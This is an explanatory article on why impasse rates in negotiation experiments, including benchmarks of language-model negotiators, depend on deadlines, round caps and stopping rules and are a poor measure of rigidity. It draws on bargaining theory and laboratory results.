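# How deadlines and episode length distort impasse rates as a measure of rigidity in AI negotiation

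## What an impasse rate measures and why it is read as rigidity

In bargaining, parties who could all gain from an agreement but want different terms try to settle on one. Economists and psychologists have long studied it in people. More recently, computer scientists have set large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to haggle over prices, split sums of money and negotiate regulations. A negotiation that ends without agreement, for whatever reason, is an impasse, and the impasse rate is the share of negotiations that end this way. Many papers on AI instead report an agreement rate, deal rate or closure rate, which is one minus the impasse rate.

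Researchers often read the impasse rate as a sign of rigidity, a negotiator's tendency to concede little or nothing even when a deal would leave both sides better off. This reading has some basis, but the rate also depends on how researchers set up the negotiation, especially how long they let the parties bargain.

### One price negotiation

Suppose a woman is selling a bicycle, and a dealer will give her $200 for it if she finds no private buyer. That $200 is her disagreement payoff, what she receives if the talks fail. It sets her reservation value, the worst terms she should accept. A private buyer can get an equivalent bicycle in a shop for $230, so he should pay no more than that. Any price between $200 and $230 is better for both of them than no deal, and these prices make up the bargaining zone. *Negotiation Impasses* (Schweinsberg, Thau and Pillutla, 2022), a review of the research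 on people, uses the same two figures and puts the width of the zone at $30. If the shop charged only $180, the zone would be empty and the two should not make a deal. An episode is one complete negotiation, from first message to recorded outcome, and a feasible episode is one whose bargaining zone is not empty.

Neither party knows the other's reservation value. The seller asks $260, the buyer offers $170, and both make concessions from there. Each message or offer is a turn, and one turn by each party makes a round. The horizon is how long the negotiation may last, in clock time, turns or rounds. It is often vague in everyday life, but in experiments with language models it is usually a round cap, a fixed maximum number of turns or rounds. If the parties haven't agreed by then, the software stops the episode and records an impasse.

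### From impasse to rigidity

When a deal was possible but the parties did not make one, people usually infer that at least one party was too rigid. Schweinsberg and colleagues find a version of this inference throughout the literature on human negotiation, where scholars have tended to regard any impasse with a non-empty bargaining zone as a failed negotiation.

Papers on AI also report slow concession alongside lost deals. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), Gemini-2.5-Pro had a low concession rate as a seller and the lowest seller deal rate among the frontier models, 91.7%, compared with 96.7% as a buyer. It captured 72.6% of the bargaining zone in the sales it closed, so the lost deals may have resulted from a profitable strategy. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) varied a constant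 that controls how fast an automated freight broker concedes. The slowest of six settings gave the highest savings and the lowest agreement rate, 57.5% of 21,000 simulated negotiations.

In the same paper, negotiations in which the broker froze its offer at least once reached agreement only 29.7% of the time, against 65.1% overall. Rigidity probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the freezes occurred mostly where the spread between the parties was narrow and there was little room to concede. Some of those negotiations would probably have failed even with a more flexible broker.

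*A deep dive into distributive concession making and the likelihood of impasses* provides better causal evidence, from an experiment in which people bargained with a confederate who made concessions in patterns set by the experimenters. Patterns that conceded less value made impasses more likely. Participants attributed the confederate's behaviour to bad character and grew angry, and their anger contributed to the impasses.

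Rigidity can raise the impasse rate, but it is harder to infer rigidity from a high impasse rate. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) tested 13 language models against a simulated counterpart, along with a few rule-based agents for comparison. One of these agents gave up just 1% of the remaining distance to its reservation value with each offer, yet it closed 92.2% of its feasible episodes. GPT-4o-mini, a small and older language model, closed 52.2%. On impasse rates alone, GPT-4o-mini would look about six times as rigid as an agent that hardly moves. A negotiator can avoid an impasse without conceding in its own offers, by waiting for the other side to come closer or by accepting what the other side proposes. The 1% agent probably accepted many of its counterpart's offers, since its deals gave it on average only about 30% of the bargaining zone.

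*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) instead measures rigidity from how offers change during a negotiation, using a Concession Rigidity Index. Human negotiators scored between 0.64 and 0.72, while GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.008 as a buyer. The humans held their positions for long stretches and conceded in bursts, but despite their high rigidity scores, they consistently reached agreements near the middle of the bargaining zone.

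### The same behaviour under two caps

A small model shows how episode length affects the impasse rate. Two parties divide 100 points, and both get nothing if they fail to agree, so any division that gives each of them something lies in the bargaining zone. Each opens by demanding 80 and lowers its demand by 3 in every later round. They have a deal once their demands add up to no more than 100. *Negotiation as a Learning Process* (Cross, 1977) uses the same settlement condition for the division of a fixed sum.

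The opening demands exceed the pie by 60 points, and each round of concessions removes 6 of them. After ten rounds, both parties demand 50 and agree.

With a cap of 8 rounds, the software stops the parties when each has come down to demanding 56 points. They are still 12 points apart, so the episode ends in an impasse. With a cap of 12, they reach a deal at 50 each in round 10. The parties make the same sequence of demands in both episodes until the shorter one ends.

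In general, if the pie is *P*, the opening demands are *D₁* and *D₂*, and the parties concede *c₁* and *c₂* per round, the number of rounds they need is

*n* = (*D₁* + *D₂* − *P*) / (*c₁* + *c₂*)

rounded up to a whole number. (A study that counts the opening demands as round 1 has to add one.) If *n* is larger than the cap, the episode ends in impasse.

In the formula, opening demands count as well as concessions. Two parties who open at 90 and concede the same 3 points a round need 14 rounds to agree, so they fail even under the cap of 12. The concession sizes matter only through their sum. If one party never moves from 80 while the other gives up 6 points a round, they too agree in round 10, at 80 to 20, and they too fail under a cap of 8. Because the outcome depends on both parties, a researcher cannot tell from an impasse which party was rigid, or whether either was.

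The formula also gives the pace of concession that a cap requires. If both sides start at 80, they have a 60-point gap to close, so together they must concede at least 7.5 points a round to finish within 8 rounds, but only 5 to finish within 12. Suppose six pairs negotiate from this starting point, and each member concedes 1 point per round in the first pair, 2 in the second, and so on up to 6. The pairs need 30, 15, 10, 8, 6 and 5 rounds to agree. Their impasse rate is therefore 50% with a cap of 8 rounds, 33% with a cap of 12, 17% with a cap of 15, and zero with a cap of 30.

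Real negotiators do not concede in equal steps. In Cross's account, each party starts out too optimistic about what the other will accept and lowers its demands as it learns, so the pace of concession depends on the speed of learning. He also notes that experienced bargainers often finish by splitting the remaining difference, which would let the parties stuck at 56 settle at once. People who know a deadline is near may concede quickly just before it, which is one cause of the deadline effect, the clustering of agreements in the last moments. The linear model therefore fits best where the parties do not know about the cap or do not react to it. It also leaves out pairs who would never agree, and under a short cap these pairs look the same as slow ones.

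Negotiators can also have good reasons to concede slowly. *Strategic Delay in Bargaining* considers a house sale in which each trader knows only his own valuation and neither can be sure that a mutually beneficial price exists, so they must learn something about each other before they can agree. A seller who cuts her price at once suggests that she values the house little, while one who holds out gives the buyer some evidence that she values it highly. An observer who stops the talks during this phase sees two people refusing to move, but they may still be finding out whether a deal is possible.

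### Who ended the negotiation

Schweinsberg and colleagues object to the usual inference for a different reason. They argue that a bargaining zone describes the pair, so its existence does not mean that both parties want a deal. A seller may turn down a profitable offer to build a reputation for toughness that will earn her more from later buyers. They call an impasse wanted if both parties see a benefit in it, forced if only one does and imposes it on the other, and unwanted if neither does. When they asked people about their most recent negotiation that ended without agreement, 17% of the cases were wanted, 39% forced and 44% unwanted.

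Rigidity, a disposition to refuse even mutually beneficial terms, fits only some of these cases. It is a plausible cause of an unwanted impasse. A party who forces an impasse may be rigid, but may also have a better offer elsewhere or be punishing an insult.

The parties under the cap of 8 fit none of the three types well. "Forced" in this scheme means forced by the other negotiator, and the review defines an impasse as a negotiation that one or both parties discontinue. At a round cap, the software ends the negotiation instead, and the parties' preferences at that moment may be unknown. Impasses caused by the rules need their own category, and AI experiments have many opportunities for them. An episode in TERMS-Bench can end in five ways: the tested agent accepts, the counterpart accepts, the agent rejects, the counterpart walks away, or the rounds run out. The last three all count as the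 same failure in the agreement rate.

The cause of an impasse matters. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) reports only five impasses among negotiations limited to between 5 and 9 turns, and in all five an agent deliberately took its outside option before the turns ran out. In *Diversity Without Fidelity*, Andric (2026) had five agents negotiate a regulation over at most 15 turns, an average of three each, with an authority to decide whatever remained open. Of 315 runs in which the agents kept no structured notes, 314 ended without agreement. In one setting, an electricity emergency, agents softened their positions in 93% of runs but never agreed. When the same models kept short notes on concessions and open issues, they reached agreement in most runs under the same turn limit. This pattern is better explained by agents holding out for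 the authority's decision, which carried no penalty for them, than by a permanent unwillingness to concede, although Andric points out that simple hand-coded negotiators mostly agreed under the same rule.

### Impasses as data

The impasse rate has been a standard outcome measure in negotiation experiments for decades. Tripp and Sondak (1992), in *An evaluation of dependent variables in experimental negotiation studies*, examined it together with Pareto efficiency. A deal is Pareto efficient if no other deal would make one party better off without making the other worse off. They define an impasse only by its result, as what happens "when negotiators do not reach an agreement", so the definition includes negotiations stopped by a cap on their length.

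According to Schweinsberg and colleagues, Tripp and Sondak described problems with four ways of analysing impasses and made two recommendations. If the instructions assign no value to an impasse, researchers should treat its outcome as missing data. If the instructions give a disagreement payoff or a reservation value, researchers should enter that value as the outcome. Other measures, such as the negotiators' satisfaction, should include pairs who failed to agree. Of the 1,015 studies that Schweinsberg and colleagues coded, only 10 followed the recommendation on missing data and 19 followed the one on substituting a value, while 585 did not mention impasses in their results.

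Both recommendations concern how to score a failed negotiation, and neither removes the influence of the horizon. Under a cap of 8, the missing-data rule would drop the three slowest of the six pairs above and average only the fast conceders. The substitution rule would give the three slow pairs zero points each, though all of them were on their way to 50.

### What else moves the rate

Small changes to an experiment can greatly change the impasse rate. Schweinsberg and colleagues describe a study of American and Taiwanese negotiators in which 29% of negotiations ended in impasse. In a second study, the researchers told negotiators to reach a valuable agreement and set a minimum score, and the rate dropped to 1.15% (one of 87 negotiations). This drop is not evidence that the people in the second study were more flexible by nature.

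The linear model isolates the effect of length. In an example from the review involving people, 46% of negotiations failed when a computer delayed each offer by 45 seconds, which added to the time pressure, compared with 14% without the delay. Knowing how much time is left is a separate influence. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, GPT-5.1 agents closed 98% to 100% of deals when the limit was set in turns, but markedly fewer when it was set in seconds and they had to estimate the time left.

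The higher a party's disagreement payoff, the less it loses by refusing a deal, and if the payoffs are high enough, no deal is worth making. One of the three regimes in TERMS-Bench is designed to have an empty bargaining zone and supplies a third of the episodes, so even an agent that made no mistakes would have an overall impasse rate of at least 33%. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring feasible and infeasible episodes separately.

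*Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) describes a tournament of automated freight negotiators in which both the rules for ending an episode and software failure could prevent a deal. Each side had six turns, and an illegal offer, such as one that retracted an earlier concession, forfeited the negotiation just as an outright rejection did. One language model, deepseek-r1:70b, ended up with a trading partner in only 2.5% of its negotiations. It ran on a workstation with a single graphics processor, and its replies kept hitting a 90-second timeout.

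## Why agreements cluster just before a deadline

The parties in the linear model concede at a steady pace, so they agree whenever their demands meet. But people who can see a clock often spend most of the time talking, waiting and rejecting offers, and then settle in the last moments.

### The pattern in experiments and in the field

The standard laboratory evidence comes from Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker (1988). They studied unstructured bargaining games, in which two people can make proposals whenever they like until time runs out, and found large concentrations of agreements very near the deadline. *Bargaining under a deadline* (Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth, 2003) reports that this concentration appears to change far less with the bargaining problem than other aspects of the outcome do.

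In an earlier experiment of the same kind, the terms of agreement depended heavily on the prizes. Roth and Malouf (1979), as described in Fanning and Wolitzky's *Reputational Bargaining* (2020), had pairs divide the probability of winning a money prize by sending proposals and free-form messages over a computer. When both players could win the same prize, they always split the probability equally. When the prize was worth three times as much to one player, some agreements clustered at equal chances and others at a 75% chance for the player with the smaller prize, which gives both the same expected winnings. Agreements came close to the deadline, and some pairs never agreed.

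Deals outside the laboratory also come late. Williams (1983), cited by Gneezy and colleagues, found that 70% of a sample of civil cases settled in the last 30 days before trial and 13% on the day of the trial. In labour negotiations, Cramton and Tracy found that 31% of contracts settled on the deadline. Many parties wait for these deadlines even though they are less strict than a cap on rounds. A union and an employer can keep talking after the old contract expires, and litigants can settle during a trial.

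Agreements may cluster just before a deadline because people need the time to work out a deal. Economists have also built several models in which the parties could agree much earlier but choose not to. The models differ on whether waiting leads to impasses, and few of them depend on a negotiator being rigid.

### The value of the last offer

Suppose two parties are dividing 100 points, and one of them can make an offer so late that the other has no time to make a counteroffer. The receiver must then take the offer or get nothing. If she cares only about her own points, she will accept even 1 point, and the proposer keeps 99. Economists call this kind of offer an ultimatum. A party who expects to make the last offer therefore has a good reason to wait until the deadline is close.

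In its pure form, this account predicts delay but no impasses, because the receiver accepts. It also doesn't require either side to be rigid, since the proposer holds out because waiting is to its advantage.

However, in experiments with a single ultimatum, proposers get far less than 99%. Receivers usually get much closer to half, apparently because people care about fairness. If the last offer is worth little more than an even split, the incentive to wait for it might be too weak to matter. Gneezy and colleagues designed the reverse ultimatum game to test this.

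In this game, a proposer offers a responder some of 25 tokens, each worth five cents. If the responder rejects the offer, the proposer can make a higher one or end the game, in which case both get nothing. Without a deadline, the responder has the advantage in theory. The highest offer the rules allow is 24 tokens, so the responder should accept it. The responder can refuse any lower offer, because a proposer who cares only about money would rather offer more than leave with nothing. The proposer should therefore end up with one token. A deadline reverses this prediction, because the proposer can wait until the last second, offer one token and keep 24.

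Ninety-six people played the game 25 times each, keeping the same role but with randomly rematched partners. Some had no deadline (300 games), some had one minute (450 games) and the rest had three minutes (450 games). The impasse rates below are calculated from the number of agreements in each group.

| Condition | Average accepted offer (of 25 tokens) | Impasse rate | When agreements came |
|---|---|---|---|
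| No deadline | 13.34 | 13% | 42% in the first 40 seconds |
| Three minutes | 11.48 | 20% | 75.6% in the last 20 seconds |
| One minute | 10.52 | 22% | 87.5% in the last 10 seconds |

The deadlines moved the division in the direction the theory predicts, but by much less than it predicts. Proposers also made some offers well before the end, and responders accepted some of them, which the theory rules out.

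A need for more time does not easily explain the late agreements. Many pairs without a deadline finished within 40 seconds, yet most pairs with a three-minute deadline used nearly all of the time. Responders generally accepted within a few seconds of the final proposal, so the proposers caused the delay. On average, the final proposal came 61 seconds later with a three-minute deadline than with none.

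The games with a deadline also ended in impasse more often, contrary to the pure last-offer account. Gneezy and colleagues count two kinds of failure separately. When a proposer pressed the button to end the game, the failure was clearly that person's choice. When time ran out, either player could have caused it, or one of them might have reacted too slowly, so the researchers don't combine the two. Failures from running out of time were far more common with a one-minute deadline than with a three-minute one. *Bargaining under time pressure from deadlines*, an experiment on a different bargaining task, also found more disagreements under tighter deadlines.

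A second version of the game shows that people can exploit a deadline with hardly any impasses. The proposer could leave the first responder and start again with a second, under a single three-minute limit. The average accepted offer was 8.45 tokens, compared with 10.60 in the same game without a deadline. Over the 25 games, players learned to settle later and responders accepted less, but only one of 225 games ended without a deal. The second responder probably helped, because the proposer could still make a deal after a first refusal, and a responder who held out could get nothing if the proposer settled with the other.

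### Offers that arrive too late

The last-offer account assumes that negotiators can time their offers exactly. Ma and Manove (1993), in *Bargaining with Deadlines and Imperfect Player Control*, drop that assumption. In their model, each offer takes a random time to reach the other side, and all delays up to a maximum are equally likely.

Suppose an offer takes up to 10 seconds to arrive, with every delay equally likely. An offer sent with 10 seconds left will certainly arrive before the deadline, but it may arrive early enough for the other party to reject it and send a counter-offer. An offer sent with 4 seconds left leaves less time for a reply, but has only a 40% chance of arriving in time. Each party must weigh the advantage of a late offer against the risk that it arrives too late.

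In equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy, the players first wait, then make and reject offers, and finally either agree late or miss the deadline. The expected division is close to even, which fits laboratory behaviour better than the 99-to-1 split in the simple account.

Impasses are therefore predicted even when neither party is rigid. Both parties may be willing to accept an even split and still end up with nothing because the last message came too late. A researcher who looked only at the outcome might mistake this for unwillingness to concede.

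### Hidden valuations and hidden deadlines

Delay can also come from what the parties don't know about each other. As in the house sale, holding out can be evidence of a strong position. In some models that Gneezy and colleagues mention, holding out is also risky, because a longer delay makes agreement before the deadline less likely.

Fuchs and Skrzypacz (2013) add a deadline to a sale in which the seller does not know how much the buyer values the good. The seller makes the offers and cannot commit to future prices. As her price falls, the buyers with the highest valuations accept first. Trade proceeds gradually until the deadline, when a group of the remaining buyers accepts at once.

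This last offer can fail even when a deal would benefit both. Suppose the remaining buyers have valuations spread evenly between 0 and 60, the good is worth nothing to the seller, and no trade is possible after the deadline. A price *p* sells with probability (60 − *p*)/60, so the seller earns *p*(60 − *p*)/60 on average. Her average earnings are highest at *p* = 30, a price that half of the remaining buyers refuse. Each of them values the good above zero, so a bargaining zone existed in every case. A lower price would have sold to more of them but earned her less on average. She refuses to go lower because she doesn't know the buyer's valuation, and a seller with no attachment to her price would do the same.

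A party may hide its deadline instead of its valuation. *Bargaining with Deadlines* (Sandholm and Vulkan, 1999) analyses automated agents that divide a fixed amount, each with a firm deadline that the other cannot see. The agents can make and accept offers at any time. An agent with plenty of time has no need to offer a compromise, so an offer suggests that the sender's deadline is near. The recipient should reject it and wait for a better one. If the recipient accepts, the sender learns that it offered too much, because it could have outlasted the recipient.

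In the model's only equilibrium outcome, both agents wait until the first deadline, when the agent facing it concedes everything. In most cases, this holds regardless of the agents' impatience or attitude to risk. The model predicts extreme delay but no impasses, at least if nothing stops the talks before the first deadline. This prediction is rather fragile, since the agent that concedes gets nothing whether it agrees or refuses.

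It also shows how misleading a record of concessions can be. If one agent's deadline is at minute 14 and the other's at minute 20, the first gives up everything at minute 14 while the second never moves. The second agent looks completely rigid, but both follow the same strategy and differ only in how much time they have. If their deadlines were swapped, their behavior would be too. If the experimenter stopped them at minute 10, neither would have conceded anything, and the impasse rate would be 100%.

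### Flexible parties who imitate stubborn ones

In *Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines* (Fanning, 2016), a small amount of rigidity can change how everybody behaves. Each party might be an obstinate type, who demands a fixed share and never accepts less. Most parties are flexible but can pretend to be obstinate in the hope that the other side gives in. Nobody knows exactly when the deadline will arrive.

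Fanning and Wolitzky explain the logic using an earlier model by Abreu and Gul, which Fanning builds on. Two parties make incompatible demands, and each must decide when to accept the other's. If a flexible party were sure that the other was obstinate, she would concede at once, because she would gain nothing by waiting. While she is unsure, she weighs the loss from waiting a little longer against the chance that the other side concedes first. In equilibrium these balance, so a flexible party is indifferent between conceding now and holding out. The longer a party holds out, the more likely she seems to be obstinate.

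In Abreu and Gul's model, waiting is costly because the parties prefer money sooner. Fanning adds the danger that the deadline arrives before anyone concedes. A simple case shows what this does to the timing. Let both parties demand a share *a* of a dollar, with *a* above one half, and let them get nothing if they fail. Assume also that they are indifferent to risk and do not mind waiting in itself. Conceding gives a party 1 − *a*, while winning the contest gives it *a*, a gain of 2*a* − 1. If *h* is the chance per second that the deadline arrives, given that it has not arrived yet, the party will be indifferent when the other concedes at a rate

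*λ* = *h* × (1 − *a*) / (2*a* − 1)

per second. The right-hand side rises and falls with *h*. Suppose that the deadline is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the last 10 seconds of a ten-minute session, and that both parties demand 60 cents. For the first 9 minutes and 50 seconds *h* is zero, so waiting is free and neither party concedes. With 8 seconds of the session left, *h* is 1/8 per second and each concedes at a rate of 0.25 per second. With 2 seconds left, the rate is 1 per second. The agreements all fall in the last 10 seconds, though nothing about the parties or their demands has changed.

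In the same case, either party may concede at any moment, or the deadline may arrive. The deadline arrives first, causing an impasse, with probability *h*/(*h* + 2*λ*), which simplifies to 2*a* − 1 when obstinate types are very rare. The impasse rate is therefore 20% when both parties demand 60 cents and 50% when both demand 75 cents. Almost all of these impasses occur between flexible parties, each of whom would have conceded a moment later.

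The example's impasse rates are high because it fixes the demands in advance. If many obstinate demands are possible, flexible parties can choose a more moderate one to imitate. Fanning shows that as obstinate types with fixed demands become vanishingly rare, outcomes converge to the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule for dividing gains, which here gives an even split. When obstinate types are more common, the model predicts many agreements at the very start, few in the middle, many close to the deadline, and some impasses. The early agreements occur because the party in the weaker position sometimes gives in immediately.

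The same deadline effect appears when the *Supplement to "Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines"* assumes that everyone knows the deadline but an agreed deal takes an unpredictable time to complete. Its example is the last day on which sports teams may transfer players, when two teams can agree before midnight and still fail to finish the paperwork.

Laboratory experiments have shown some of this imitation. In *Bargaining and reputation* (2014), Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer had people bargain with either another person or a computer that never moved from a fixed demand, without telling them which. The participants made the computer's demand more often than people in a control group who always faced a human. But many still asked for an equal split, and there was more delay than the theory predicts. Fanning and Wolitzky point out that the theory also fits older experiments poorly. In Abreu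 and Gul's model, a party who changes a demand reveals that it is flexible and must concede almost at once, whereas people in those experiments often made small changes that didn't lead to an agreement.

*What Slips the Mind Stalls the Deal* (2025) offers a newer explanation that doesn't require obstinate types. It attributes both delay and the deadline effect to absentmindedness, meaning that bargainers forget their own past actions and don't know what time it is. This seems most plausible when a "player" is an organisation, whose members share goals but struggle to communicate.

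### Making it less attractive to wait

If strategy causes much of the delay, changing the rules should change when agreements happen. Güth, Levati and Maciejovsky (2005) tested this in *Deadline Effects in Sequential Bargaining* by varying the number of bargaining periods, whether the amount to be divided stayed constant or shrank over time, and whether the players kept their roles or alternated.

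Shrinking pies and alternating roles both led to earlier agreements. When the pie shrinks, each period of waiting leaves the players less to divide. Alternating roles probably helps by preventing one player from controlling every offer up to the last. Move order matters in AI tasks for a similar reason.

However, only alternating roles significantly reduced the number of impasses. With a shrinking pie, pairs who reached a deal did so sooner, but the number who failed to reach one did not drop significantly. The same rule change can therefore affect the timing of agreements and the impasse rate differently, so a researcher cannot use one as a substitute for the other.

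### What an early cut-off records

The reverse ultimatum game shows how badly an early cut-off can distort the impasse rate. With three minutes to bargain, the players reached 359 agreements in 450 games, about 271 of them in the last 20 seconds. If the software had stopped every game without warning after 2 minutes and 40 seconds, only about 88 agreements would have come in time, and the recorded impasse rate would have been 80% instead of 20%. The players would have behaved in exactly the same way up to that point.

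The three-minute players would probably have behaved differently if they had been warned of an earlier cut-off. Players with a one-minute deadline also settled at the last moment, long before most of the three-minute players did, so people seem to time their agreements to whatever deadline they know about. Impasse rates should be most distorted when the researcher ends the negotiation earlier than the parties expect.

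Some negotiators who hold out may really be rigid. In Fanning's model, an obstinate party and a flexible party imitating it make the same demand until the imitator concedes, often only near the deadline. An experiment that stops earlier records the same refusal from both, so its impasse rate cannot show how many would have conceded.

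## Whether more time produces fewer impasses

In the linear model, a longer horizon cannot raise the impasse rate, because any pair that agrees within 8 rounds would also agree within 12. More time prevented most impasses in some experiments with people, made no difference in others, and roughly doubled the impasse rate in at least one.

### Three clock limits

In Karagözoğlu and Kocher's *Bargaining under time pressure from deadlines* (2019), more time greatly reduced impasses. Pairs of students played department heads dividing a salary budget, and a general-knowledge quiz decided which of them was the high performer. According to the instructions, management used to pay the high performer 14,000 points and the low performer 7,000. A die roll then set the new budget at either 15,000 or 27,000 points. The two could exchange proposals and chat messages in any order. Each pair bargained once,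 and both players got nothing if time ran out.

With ten minutes to bargain, 4.5% of pairs failed to agree (4 of 89), compared with 31.4% with 90 seconds (22 of 70) and 38.1% with 45 seconds (8 of 21).

Pairs still bargained under the 90-second limit, making 5.2 proposals on average, compared with 11.5 in the ten-minute group. Karagözoğlu and Kocher chose the limit so that people would have time for several offers and at least short messages, as they explain in *Bargaining under Time Pressure* (2015), an earlier version of the paper. The shorter limit did not make people open more aggressively. First demands added up to 117% of the budget in the 90-second group and 119% in the ten-minute group.

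Concessions were also similar, but the way Karagözoğlu and Kocher measured them weakens this comparison. They defined a concession as the difference between a person's first demand and final share, which exists only for pairs who agreed. In those pairs, the two concessions must add up to the initial gap, so similar gaps almost guarantee similar concessions. The groups differed more clearly in speed. Pairs who agreed took an average of 395 seconds with the ten-minute limit, while those with the 90-second limit closed a gap of nearly the same size in 78 seconds.

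As in the reverse ultimatum game, people adjusted to the limit they knew about. Only 11 of the 89 pairs given ten minutes agreed within the first two, so stopping them without warning after 90 seconds would have produced an impasse rate of at least 88%.

The extra time still helped in the last five seconds. At that point 30 of the ten-minute pairs had not agreed, and 26 of them then did. Of the 90-second pairs, 46 were still bargaining and 24 of them agreed. The ten-minute pairs had probably learned more about what the other side would accept, so one last concession was more often enough.

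### The gap between first proposals

A wide gap between first proposals led to impasses mainly when time was short. The regression estimates in the published paper imply that a pair with 90 seconds has about an 18% chance of an impasse if its demands exceed the budget by 5%, and about a 45% chance if they exceed it by 30%. With ten minutes, the chance is about 5% in both cases. These figures are rough, since only four ten-minute pairs reached an impasse and the evidence that the gap matters more under time pressure is fairly weak. But they fit the linear model, where a wider gap takes longer to close.

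The design gave each side a defensible reason for its opening demand. High performers asked for 69% on average, close to the two-thirds they would have received in the past, while low performers asked for about half. Karagözoğlu and Kocher think these competing standards made it hard to settle quickly. They also suspect that people who bargained only once underestimated how much time they would need, in which case the effect might shrink with practice.

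### Three attempts or five

*Concession Bargaining* (2017), by Alberti, Fischer, Güth and Tsutsui, found that a longer horizon led to more impasses. The 288 participants bargained in pairs over 650 points. If a pair failed to agree, one player received 175 points and the other 25, so an agreement could give them up to 450 extra points in total.

At each attempt, both players entered a demand at the same time, and they had a deal if the demands totaled 650 or less. After a failed attempt, each player could repeat their demand or lower it by at least 25 points. If neither lowered it, the game ended immediately in an impasse. Everyone played some games with up to three attempts and some with up to five.

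The researchers also varied what players learned along the way:

- When players had to enter their demands for every attempt in advance, the agreement rate was 93% with three attempts and 80% with five.
- When they learned only that the previous attempt had failed, it was 90% with three and 88% with five.
- When they saw each other's demands, it was 91% with three and 75% with five.

Across all games combined, the impasse rate rose from 9% to 19%. That increase is statistically significant, although none of the individual differences is.

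With five attempts, the odds that a player would refuse to concede at a given attempt were about twice as high as with three. When players did concede, they gave up about 7 points less if they had the low disagreement payoff and 15 points less if they had the high one. The higher impasse rate therefore went along with more stubborn behaviour. But the same people played under both limits, so the extra stubbornness was a response to the number of attempts and can't be a fixed trait.

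### Why the results point in opposite directions

A clock limits the time for thinking and typing, while a cap on attempts limits only the number of offers. The instructions in *Concession Bargaining* set no time limit for entering a demand, so players with three attempts had no particular need to rush, and two more attempts could not make them less rushed.

The number of offers alone probably does not explain the contrast, because it was similar in the two experiments. Pairs in the department-head experiment made about 5 proposals under the 90-second limit and 11 or 12 under the ten-minute limit. In the other experiment, a pair could enter at most 6 demands in the short game and 10 in the long one.

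Another possible explanation is that a longer horizon lets people postpone their concessions. A player with five attempts can stand firm at the second and still have three left. Harinck and De Dreu (2004), whom Karagözoğlu and Kocher cite, similarly found that people may get stuck early in a negotiation more often when time pressure is low. But many of the ten-minute pairs waited until the last seconds and still agreed.

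The stopping rule in *Concession Bargaining* made waiting much riskier, because it ended the game if both players stood firm at the same attempt, leaving no chance to concede later. Impasses of this kind rose from 3.8% of games with three attempts to 17.7% of games with five. Impasses in which players kept conceding but ran out of attempts fell from 5.2% to 1.4%. The extra attempts helped some slow pairs reach agreement, as the linear model predicts, but many more pairs broke down along the way.

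A longer game also has more points at which players can end it by standing firm together. There are two such points in a game with three attempts and four in a game with five. If the risk were the same at each point, the rate of these breakdowns would rise from 3.8% with three attempts to no more than about 7.5% with five. The actual rate was more than twice that, and breakdowns were already common at the second and third attempts. The extra points therefore explain only part of the increase, and the rest probably comes from players being more reluctant to concede.

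Some players may have misunderstood the rule. Only 55% correctly answered a true-or-false question about it, barely better than guessing. The software then gave them the right answer. Those who got it wrong were not significantly more likely to refuse to concede, but many of the correct answers may have been lucky guesses, so this comparison cannot rule out confusion.

### A direct test of the stopping rule

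In *Ultimatum Concession Bargaining*, Felli, Güth and colleagues ran a similar game with and without the stopping rule. A proposer and a responder divided €11, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. The proposer entered a series of offers that could only rise, and the responder a series of minimum acceptable amounts that could only fall. They reached a deal at the first attempt in which the offer met the minimum. Each of the 280 participants played 15 games with three attempts and 15 with five.

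The table sets the results beside those of the other two experiments. All figures are percentages of negotiations.

| Experiment | Limit | Neither side conceded | Limit reached | Impasse rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karagözoğlu and Kocher | 45 seconds | – | 38.1 | 38.1 |
| | 90 seconds | – | 31.4 | 31.4 |
| | 10 minutes | – | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| *Concession Bargaining* | 3 attempts | 3.8 | 5.2 | 9.0 |
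| | 5 attempts | 17.7 | 1.4 | 19.1 |
| Felli and colleagues, no stopping rule | 3 attempts | – | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| | 5 attempts | – | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Felli and colleagues, stopping rule | 3 attempts | 3.0 | 8.2 | 11.2 |
| | 5 attempts | 8.0 | 5.0 | 13.0 |

Felli and colleagues found that, without the stopping rule, two extra attempts delayed agreement but did not change the impasse rate. With the rule, the extra attempts led to more breakdowns from mutual refusal and fewer failures at the limit, as in *Concession Bargaining*. These changes nearly cancelled out, and the small rise in total impasses was not statistically significant.

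The stopping rule therefore explains some of the contrast between the first two experiments, but probably not all of it. Players in *Ultimatum Concession Bargaining* had 30 games to learn from, compared with four in *Concession Bargaining*, and their impasses became rarer with practice. They also had no guaranteed points, whereas a player who was sure of 175 had less to lose by holding out.

### Time pressure in other tasks

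An ultimatum game leaves no room to postpone a concession, so it can isolate the effect of hurry. Sutter, Kocher and Strauß (2003), in *Bargaining under time pressure in an experimental ultimatum game*, compared responders who had to decide quickly with others who had more time. According to Karagözoğlu and Kocher, hurried responders rejected about 60% of offers and the others about 20%. The hurried group rejected many offers below an even split, while the others mostly rejected only those below a fifth of the total. The difference disappeared when people played repeatedly with new partners, so it may reflect inexperience more than any lasting effect of time pressure.

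*Time pressure and closing of the mind in negotiation* (2003) offers a possible reason for such effects. It starts from the hypothesis that people under time pressure are less motivated to think through information and rely more on mental shortcuts when deciding what to demand. If both sides use the same shortcut, such as an even split, they may agree faster. The department heads had two shortcuts to choose from, and each side tended to prefer the one that favoured it.

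The wider literature mostly suggests the opposite. *The Impact of Time Pressure in Negotiation* (Stuhlmacher, Gillespie and Champagne, 1998) combined the results of earlier experiments and found that high time pressure led to more concessions and made agreement more likely. Time pressure affected negotiators' strategy more in simple negotiations and close to the deadline, and less when the opponent was inflexible. The analysis pooled different forms of time pressure, so its average cannot show the effect of a particular clock or cap. Karagözoğlu and Kocher add that many studies outside economics did not pay people according to how well they bargained. Payment can't be the whole explanation, though, because participants in *Concession Bargaining* earned real money and still conceded more under the shorter limit.

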